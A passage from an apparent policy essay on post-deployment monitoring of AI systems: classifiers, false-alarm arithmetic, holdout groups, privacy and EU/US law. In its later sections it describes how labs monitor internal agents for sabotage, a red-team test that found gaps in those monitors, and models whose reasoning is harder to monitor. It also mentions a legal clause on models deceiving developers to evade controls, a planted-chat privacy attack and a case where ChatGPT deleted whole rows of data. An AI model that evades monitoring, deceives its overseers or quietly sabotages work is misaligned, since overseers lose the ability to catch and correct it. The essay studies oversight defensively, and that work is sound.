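A lack of comments wasn't evidence of good notes either, because a doctor can correct a mistake without telling anyone. Raj Ratwani of the MedStar Health Research Institute said his organisation's evaluations had found several errors per appointment in draft notes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. He was describing a different organisation, and possibly different products. But if the scribe in the hospital study made even one error per appointment, fewer than one in a hundred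 of its errors led to a comment.

Problems like these led researchers to look for side effects in patients' health records. *Comprehend Medical* (2019), a paper on software that extracts information from medical text, describes databases of voluntary reports as incomplete, inaccurate and biased. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to set up a system, now called Sentinel, that actively searches insurance claims and health records. In the heart attack example, an investigator with such records could count heart attacks among everyone who took the drug and among similar patients who took a different drug. By the usual formula, about 163,000 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference, even if none of their doctors suspected anything.

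Health records also have gaps. *Comprehend Medical* notes that doctors under-record side effects and that much of the useful information is in free text. The two groups of patients may also differ in ways that the records don't show. Still, no one has to connect a heart attack with the drug for it to be recorded.

### Failures that nobody thinks to report

Even the vaccine test required a prior suspicion. Dai and colleagues selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and they acknowledge that an administrator in early 2021 would have known to do so only because doctors had begun to publish individual cases. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who build AI systems for *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* and found a related limit, which is that users' reports help only where users can understand the system's input and see its output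 directly.

Software that looks for new topics in people's posts can reduce the need to know what to look for. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT without choosing topics beforehand. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about becoming emotionally attached to it started becoming more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers show that their method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it, without any of the people posting having to know that there was a trend.

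People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and they had to notice something in their own lives that seemed worth posting about. Posts are also hard to sort. Rowe and colleagues used an AI model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts as being about harm from AI, including grief over companion chatbots that companies had shut down. When they checked 50 of these posts, only 35 were really about such harm.

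People have much less to post about when persuasion is hidden. In the sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 14.6% of the people a chatbot secretly steered (59 of 403) sensed some bias, compared with 11.7% of those who used an ordinary search page (47 of 402). That difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose an online shop with a million customers a month replaces its search page with such a chatbot, and 1% of the customers who sense bias complain. Complaints would rise from 1,170 a month to 1,460. That rise is too large to be chance, but the shop couldn't rule out a change in people's willingness to complain. A news story about hidden advertising would produce the same rise if it made suspicious customers a quarter more likely to write in. In the earlier formula, *β* and *b* would then both be about 1.25, so the complaints would be no evidence of extra harm. Yet with the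 chatbot, about 183,000 more customers a month would pick a sponsored product if they behaved like the participants.

The shop would learn more by randomly assigning customers to the search page or the chatbot and then asking them whether they had sensed any bias. This would also reach customers who sensed bias but weren't annoyed enough to complain. By the usual sample-size formula, the shop would need answers from about 2,100 people in each group to detect the difference between 11.7% and 14.6%. If only one in ten replied, it would have to ask about 21,000 people in each group, and those who replied might be unusually suspicious.

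Comparing the two groups' choices would work much better than asking what they noticed. The gap in sponsored choices (40.7% versus 22.4%) was wide enough to detect with about 100 people in each group. But the comparison requires assigning customers at random and knowing which products were sponsored, and an outsider reading complaints can do neither.

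## What can a provider learn from its own records?

A provider can do both, and for its whole service at once. It can store every request and answer along with the date, the model version, the instructions it was following and the server that produced the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI traced the server faults and the goblins by sorting answers by details like these. A provider also decides who gets which version, so it can try an update on a random 1% of users and compare them with the other 99%.

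### Where the records stop

A provider's record usually ends when the user closes the conversation. If a woman moves her savings after getting poor advice, the log contains only a question, an answer and perhaps a thank-you. Sharma and colleagues could tell that some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but only because those people came back and told Claude.

The log also contains little evidence of what a person thought before the first message. A provider can't infer a user's earlier views on the death penalty from requests about recipes and spreadsheets, so it would have to ask about them beforehand, as Williams-Ceci's team did.

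Some harms appear only in what people do with the answers. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, give the example of several teams in one organisation using the same writing assistant. Each text suits its purpose, but over time unrelated documents come to share a narrative structure. They argue that records of requests and answers are a poor way to find such effects, since people copy, adapt and combine the texts elsewhere. They suggest watching for signs such as sudden jumps in volume or similar texts appearing in different places, but they don't test how well this works.

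### Sorting conversations by machine

Nobody can read a billion conversations, so providers use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as "flattering" and "not flattering". To build one, a provider defines the failure, has people label a few thousand conversations, and trains or instructs a model to apply the same labels. It then runs the model on all the conversations and has people check a random sample of the results.

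If a failure is common, even a mediocre classifier is good enough to compare two versions. Suppose an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 11%. With perfect labels, the provider would need about 14,700 answers from each version to detect the change. With a classifier that catches 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the flagged share rises from 12.5% to 13.25%, and the provider needs about 31,300 answers from each version. If a service has a billion conversations a day and 1% of its users have the update, those users produce that many answers in less than five minutes.

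The provider can make this comparison without knowing the false alarm rate, as long as the rate is the same for both versions. But the update may change the rate. If the updated model uses more exclamation marks, and the classifier mistakes them for flattery, the flagged share will rise even though the model flatters no more than before.

A classifier like this finds only the faults somebody has thought to define. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for other faults in ChatGPT. Where users' settings allow it, AI judges search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group similar problems.

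Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so this could mean 2% instead of 1%, or 40% instead of 20%. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, which the user discovered only after running it. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same kind of question, and the repetition made a harmless question annoying.

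Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults. The judges also detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. But the search starts from a worsening in the user's mood, so it will probably miss most flattery, which tends to improve people's moods.

### Summaries of a million conversations

A provider can also sort conversations without deciding beforehand what counts as a failure. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do this while keeping private details from its staff. It works in five steps:

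1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and a further check removes summaries that still contain private information.
5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

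Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at the same rate a billion would cost about $490,000. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines, a pattern that was invisible in any single conversation.

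Small biases are harder to find this way because Clio normally groups conversations by what people asked for, so slightly unfair ratings of job applications would end up in the same group as fair ones. To find the bias, an analyst would also have to record each applicant's demographic group and score, then compare the scores by demographic group. Rare failures may be lost in step 3. The published study of how people use Claude also left out business customers, whose agents do much of the work in which sabotage could go unnoticed.

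People still need to read some conversations chosen at random, since that is the only way to learn how often the automated tools are wrong. Like the user, a reader won't notice a small bias in one answer, but she can recognise a false alarm. Tamkin and colleagues mention that this work is repetitive and that some of the material is distressing.

### One real case among a thousand flags

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If a dangerous answer occurs once in a million conversations, a billion conversations contain 1,000 of them. The monitor flags 990 of these, along with about a million harmless conversations, so about one flag in a thousand is correct. At one minute per flag, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all.

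A better catch rate would hardly help. Raising it to 100% would add ten real cases and leave the million false alarms.

The provider could have a slower, more careful monitor recheck the flags. If that monitor catches 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it passes on 891 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, which a small team could read. But this assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the first monitor wrongly flags a harmless conversation, such as a novelist's request for help with a suicide scene, the second is more likely than usual to make the same mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations it receives, the team gets 50,000 false alarms along with the 891 real cases.

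OpenAI has published a method called LASER that also combines checks that need little compute with checks that need a lot. It uses simple classifiers and reasoning models together to pick out the data most worth evaluating. This can save a lot of work, but it may miss a dangerous answer of a kind that none of its classifiers would flag.

### Subtracting the false alarms

A provider that only wants to know how common a failure is doesn't have to check every flag. The flagged rate consists of the real cases that the monitor catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

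flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well for common failures. If a monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 3% of conversations, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.89, or about 2.2%. If the false alarm rate is really 1.1%, the estimate only drops to 2.1%.

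When a failure is very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers. Throughout the table, a billion conversations contain 1,000 dangerous answers, and the provider believes its monitor's false alarm rate is 0.1%.

| Actual false alarm rate | Flags | Dangerous answers, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099% | 991,000 | −9,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
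| 0.1001% | 1,002,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.101% | 1,011,000 | 11,100 |

One extra false alarm per million harmless conversations doubles the estimated number of dangerous answers, and a slightly larger error in the other direction makes the estimate negative. To measure the false alarm rate to within one in a million, people would have to check about 3.8 billion harmless conversations. If they checked 10,000 and found ten that the monitor had wrongly flagged, the actual rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

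Reading a random sample of the flags works much better and doesn't require knowing the false alarm rate. In 10,000 flags, a careful reader should find about ten real cases, which implies that about 1,000 of the million flags are real. With so few cases, chance could easily make her estimate wrong by a factor of two. And if she mistakes one in a thousand harmless conversations for a dangerous one, she will count about 20 cases instead of ten.

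A provider can't find what its monitor missed by reading the flagged conversations. In this example, the monitor missed ten dangerous answers among some 999 million conversations it didn't flag. The provider has to estimate the catch rate by running the monitor on examples it already knows are dangerous, but a new kind of failure may not resemble them.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A week-long trial can't show what an update does to people over six months. To find slow effects, a provider can keep a random group of users, chosen before the release, on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. At the start and again months later, it asks both groups the same questions, for example about their political opinions or how often they check the model's answers, and compares the changes.

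About 15,700 people per group would be enough to detect the one-point shift in political opinion in the earlier example. If only one in ten answered both surveys, the provider would have to ask 157,000 in each group, or about one in 7,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The provider should also try to survey people who have stopped using the service. If an update drives away the angriest users, a survey of those who remain will make the update look popular.

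A held-back group reveals only differences between the two versions. If both versions lean equally towards "yes" on a political question, the groups will change together and the provider will see no difference between them. The comparison also gets weaker over time, because people in the held-back group read emails and articles that others have written with the new version.

Keeping some users on the old version can also harm them. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, the provider has to give everyone the fix, which slightly changes the old version. Providers also replace their models often, and keeping an old one running takes computing power that they could use elsewhere.

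### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the agents that work inside it. The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The next three are a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

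*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test, conducted for METR, that found several gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Internal records have already revealed failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI built new tests and began to monitor the whole sequence of steps in a task before it restored limited access. A monitor that judges one step at a time can miss problems, because a step such as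 copying a file may be harmless in itself but worrying if the agent has just looked up how to avoid a restriction.

Monitors that read only a model's answers and written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

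One response is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic has trained Claude to translate into readable text. According to Lindsey, monitors based on tools of this kind already run in production but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. If they improve, they could help most with quiet sabotage, since a deliberate flaw may differ from an honest mistake only in the internal activity that produced it. They will also raise false alarms, and nobody has an independent translation to check them against.

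OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring as one of several methods, along with fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

### What each kind of privacy hides

Some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, so a provider that searches every conversation can do harm. But most ways of protecting users' privacy make some failures harder to find.

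Clio protects privacy through a series of steps, each of them imperfect. Tamkin and colleagues audited its output for 5,000 conversations and found no group summaries with private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that such a system can still leak private information. They ran a copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and added chats designed to make its summaries reveal what one patient had said. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations.

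In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations to expose someone else's conversations. They think only formal guarantees will protect users adequately, and they name Urania as a system that provides such guarantees.

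Differential privacy, the usual formal guarantee, adds random noise to each statistic so that the result reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data went into it. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by about 14. If a model recommends interviews for 480,000 of a million applicants from one group and 500,000 of a million from another, the provider will still see the gap. But if ten people received a dangerous answer, the noise will hide them.

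The provider usually wants more than one statistic. If it publishes 100 counts about the same people, the simplest way to keep the same overall protection is to make the noise in each count 100 times as large, which raises it to about 1,400. The gap of 20,000 interviews would still be obvious, but the noise could hide even 1,000 dangerous answers. Clio's rule against small groups, which protects unusual people, also hides unusual failures.

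Deleting conversations makes it harder to find failures that develop slowly or that nobody suspected at the time. A provider that deletes them after 30 days can't check last year's when someone becomes suspicious. It can keep daily totals, but only for things it thought to count. If OpenAI had kept only totals for swear words, it couldn't have worked out later when its models began to mention goblins.

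Ordinary encryption protects a conversation on its way to the provider, whose computers decrypt it so that the model can answer. Stronger systems hide it from the provider's staff even while the model is working. A monitor could run inside such a system and release only totals, but then nobody could read a sample of the flagged conversations. To estimate how common a rare failure is, the provider would have to use the correction formula with a guess at the false alarm rate.

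A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to share anything with the model's developer. It has records of the model's answers and, unlike a chatbot provider, may know what happened to the patients afterwards. But it has far fewer cases than a chatbot provider. With 500 relevant answers for each of two groups, it could detect only a gap of about nine percentage points or more. If 20 such hospitals used the same version in the same way and pooled their totals, they could detect a gap of two points without showing anyone a patient's conversation.

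## Who should do the watching, and who pays?

A provider has the best records of what its model does, but it also bears the cost of any faults they reveal. Suppose a provider suspects that its model is biased. Searching the records would cost $1 million, and fixing the bias would keep customers worth $2 million. The search is worthwhile unless finding the bias would also bring $5 million in fines and legal claims, in which case the provider is better off not knowing. Higher fines for known faults would give it more reason not to look, whereas a fine for failing to look would give it a reason to search.

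The other candidates have different blind spots and different reasons to keep quiet:

| Who watches | What it can see | What it gains by looking | What it gains by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Nearly every request and answer | A better product | No repair bill and no evidence for a lawsuit |
| Large customer | Its own use, and often the results | Better work from the model | No evidence of its own discrimination |
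| Insurer | Claims, and what its clients disclose | Fewer and more predictable losses | No claims from people who never learn of the harm |
| Independent auditor | What it can test from outside, or what the provider shows it | Fees and a reputation | Repeat business |
| User association | Its own tests and conversations that members share | Members and publicity | Little, unless a provider funds it |
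| Public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Success at its job | No fight with a powerful industry |

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the companies that host models, those that build applications on them, the users, and the people affected by that use. None of these groups sees everything. A job applicant can miss out on an interview because of a model she has never used. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, hundreds of companies may run it on their own machines, and no single provider has all the records.

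### Watchers with a large stake

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why anyone watches a company's managers in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986). In their model, a large shareholder searches for improvements and can force them through by taking over the company. The small shareholders do nothing and still benefit from the rise in value, so the large one profits mainly on the shares she already owns. If she has 10% of the company, an improvement worth $1 million earns her $100,000, which pays for a lot of searching. She searches more when her stake is larger. Of 456 large American companies, 354 had a shareholder with at least 5%.

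A large customer of an AI model is in a similar position, and its complaints may be taken more seriously than an individual's. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. Only 48 of the cases had a recorded response, and nearly all the information came from the media.

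The comparison does not hold when the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a bank uses a model to shortlist job applicants, and the model favours one group over another by two percentage points. With 10,000 applicants from each group a year, the bank has just enough data to find the gap. But it has little reason to look, because it fills its vacancies with people who are about as good either way, and a check would create evidence that rejected applicants could use against it. It will check how the model handles invoices much more carefully, because errors there can lose it money.

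An insurer that covers 500 employers against discrimination claims could ask for all their hiring figures and pool them. It would also have reason to worry if the employers shared a model, because insurers depend on losses that mostly happen independently, and one fault in that model could lead to claims against all 500 at once. But harm that nobody notices produces no claims, and an insurer that uncovers a hidden bias may have to pay the resulting claims. Insurers are therefore better suited to watching for sabotaged software, where the client eventually notices a loss, than for small biases or gradual persuasion.

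### Paying someone else to look

Douglas Diamond, in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), asked why people lend through banks rather than directly. If *m* lenders each check a borrower at a cost of *K*, they spend *m* × *K* on the same work, or each leaves it to the others. If they delegate the job to a bank, they pay *K* once, plus a cost *D* for keeping the bank honest. Delegation makes sense when

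*K* + *D* < *m* × *K*,

provided that it also costs less than leaving the borrower unwatched. For a shared AI model, *m* is enormous. An audit that costs $100,000 comes to 10 cents for each of a million users, so they could afford to spend several times as much again on keeping the auditor honest.

Keeping the auditor honest is harder. In Diamond's model, a bank promises its depositors a fixed repayment and is penalized if it can't pay. This gives the bank a reason to check its borrowers properly, and if it does so across many independent loans, it will almost always be able to pay and avoid the penalty. An AI auditor makes no such promise. If it reports that it found no bias, users can't tell whether it searched thoroughly or barely looked, and they may never find out.

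A client could test the auditor on models with planted faults. Suppose the auditor claims an 80% chance of detecting a two-point bias but finds only two of ten planted ones. If the claim were true, the chance of finding so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For the experiment, some factories were assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to pass a factory wrongly, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits still mostly depend on the goodwill of the company under review, as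 with the outside review that Anthropic could have vetoed.

A user association could hire auditors. Consumer groups pay for product tests partly by selling the results to members, which gives people a reason to join. A paired audit for bias needs only ordinary access to the model, so it would suit such a group well. But non-members can still benefit from any repair without paying. A public agency can avoid this problem by making everyone pay, and it can demand records that an association can't get.

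### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act set duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, after those systems go on sale. Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days after they become aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

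These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but set no new date for either article. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the two duties probably have no systems to apply to. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a hiring or credit system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be covered only if it is substantially modified later. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A hiring tool that a private company launches in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

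The amendment also helps customers who want to check for bias. It extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to cover detecting bias in any AI system, where this is strictly necessary. Orrick points out that it doesn't require anyone to check.

### Can a slightly raised rate be a serious incident?

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Bias in hiring could be such a breach. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which suggests that statistical failures could count. But the draft limits reports of rights breaches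 to those that interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale, so that authorities aren't flooded with reports that need no action.

A two-point gap in interview rates could meet the test of scale if the system screens millions of applicants, but it is much less clear whether the gap is significant. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, but a system that interviews 48% of one group and 50% of another doesn't exclude either group.

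It is also hard to prove that a fault caused harm. Suppose a fault raises the share of borrowers whom a system wrongly refuses from 2% to 3%. The system then wrongly refuses 3,000 of every 100,000 borrowers, 1,000 of them because of the fault. Any one of the 3,000 has only a 1 in 3 chance of having been refused because of the fault. The draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. If an authority applied that test to each refusal separately, none would pass, although the fault clearly did harm. A fault has to more than double a rate before it is the more likely cause of any single case. Article 73 itself requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, so an authority that considered the refusals together could find one.

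The time limit for a report also starts only when the provider, or in some cases its customer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never compares groups may never become aware of a gap between them. Article 72 is more promising than Article 73 for statistical failures because it requires providers to collect evidence before anyone has complained. Its reach will depend on what the monitoring plans must measure. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for these plans, but has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template that providers can follow.

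### California and New York

The American state laws cover the developers of the most powerful models and focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

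A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours in either state. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
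- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". In that incident, a model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, do something without human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escape control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that California uses the same definition. If 60 people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident, and the chatbot's conduct probably wouldn't fit any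 of the three kinds.

| Failure | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias | Article 72 monitoring could find it in hiring or credit, but a duty to report it is doubtful | Not covered |
| Gradual persuasion | Mostly not covered, since an ordinary assistant isn't a high-risk system | Not covered |
| Rare dangerous output | A death or serious injury is reportable for high-risk systems | Covered only in a catastrophe, such as one involving a biological weapon |
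| Quiet sabotage | Reportable if it leads to one of the listed harms in a high-risk system | Covered if the model deceives its developer and makes a catastrophe more likely |

Under a separate EU rule, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. The official reporting form dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The rule could cover a death linked to an ordinary chatbot, but providers still have to report only after a serious event.

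The rule on deception is the state laws' best provision for hidden failures because developers must report even if nobody has been hurt, though they have to discover the deception first. New York also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal a growing risk before an incident happens.

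MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the financial regulator running the New York scheme may consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator could therefore try to ask for failure rates without new legislation. An earlier version of the law would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement.

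Congress may override both laws. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. If each audit examined the model on a single day, the audits would have about a 1 in 6 chance of catching a 30-day fault like Claude's routing fault. To avoid missing such faults, auditors would have to examine records from the whole period between audits.

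### Why small losses rarely reach court

A woman who loses $27 a year to biased investment advice won't hire a lawyer, even if she learns of the bias. Group lawsuits can combine many such losses and force a company to hand over records that no outsider could otherwise see.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including age. He noticed a pattern because he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and got none. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over, who could choose to join. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. The court didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

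American federal courts also require each person who claims damages to have suffered concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It had not sent out reports on the other 6,332.

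Most job applicants whom a model scores slightly too low are like those 6,332. The few who lost an interview suffered a concrete harm, but they would have to show that the low score caused it. State courts can apply looser rules.

### Proposals for public monitoring

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, and letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that broad criteria would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Starting narrowly makes sense for a new agency, but it leaves small biases and gradual persuasion to voluntary reports, which are least likely to reveal them. The criteria could widen later, much as the FDA's Sentinel system began with a narrow set of side effects and expanded as its equipment and methods improved.

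Those who report faults also need some protection. American pilots can report safety problems to a scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and in return get protection from civil liability and from penalties such as licence suspension. Similar protection might encourage AI providers to report faults, but victims would lose compensation if it also blocked lawsuits. A narrower version could waive regulatory fines for faults that a provider finds and reports promptly, while leaving victims free to sue.

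Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to ask for some of it directly, including how much each industry uses a model and for what purposes. Britain's statistics office already receives totals from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. Usage figures would show, for example, that many employers screen applicants with the same model, though not whether the model was biased. They would also supply the total number of uses, which is needed to turn a count of complaints into a rate.

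To find that out, an agency could require providers to measure certain failure rates each month and report any gap above a set size. If a provider checked 20 rates a month with a false alarm rate of 5%, it would report about 12 false alarms a year. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would report about one every four years. Detecting a two-point gap would then take about 21,300 answers per group instead of 9,800. A large provider could easily collect that many, but a hospital would find it hard. A provider might also focus its model's training on the listed failures and neglect the rest.

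### Secrets, surveillance and the cost of looking hard

Trade secrets are a manageable obstacle if an agency receives information that the public doesn't. In New York, developers may black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, but they must give a reason and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both New York and California. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, according to the legal research site Counsel Stack, and New York will start a year later. Combining several companies' incidents in a summary could protect their secrets, but it wouldn't help users choose between the companies.

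Surveillance worries me more, because a government that can search people's conversations can look for dissent as easily as for faults. Stein and Dunlop warn that such scanning would limit political freedom, and mention monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries as an option. That would help with sabotage and biased hiring but exclude most private conversations, where persuasion and dangerous advice occur. For private conversations, an agency could demand totals without the conversations themselves. Independent researchers would be better placed to study political persuasion, since the government has an interest in what people come to believe.

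Reporting can also make the companies that search hardest look the worst. Suppose two providers' models each give 1,000 dangerous answers a year. One provider searches thoroughly and reports 500, while the other hardly searches and reports five. A newspaper comparing the counts would call the careful provider a hundred times as dangerous. If each provider also had to publish the share of dangerous answers it catches, as measured by an independent test, the figures would be 50% and 0.5%, and readers could work out that both models gave about 1,000 dangerous answers.

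Monitoring has to be funded even when it finds nothing. The EU's AI Office, which supervises systems that providers build on their own models, can order companies to keep data and open their systems to inspection, but it can recover its costs only if it finds a breach. New York instead charges large developers a proportional share of its oversight office's running costs, whether or not they have done anything wrong. If a national monitoring body cost $50 million a year, that would be about 4 cents for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for the 2024 financial year, as Gailmard and colleagues note.

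Developers who pay for a regulator may lobby to keep its budget small. But a developer that dislikes the regulator's findings still has to pay its share, whereas a company can stop hiring an auditor whose findings it dislikes.
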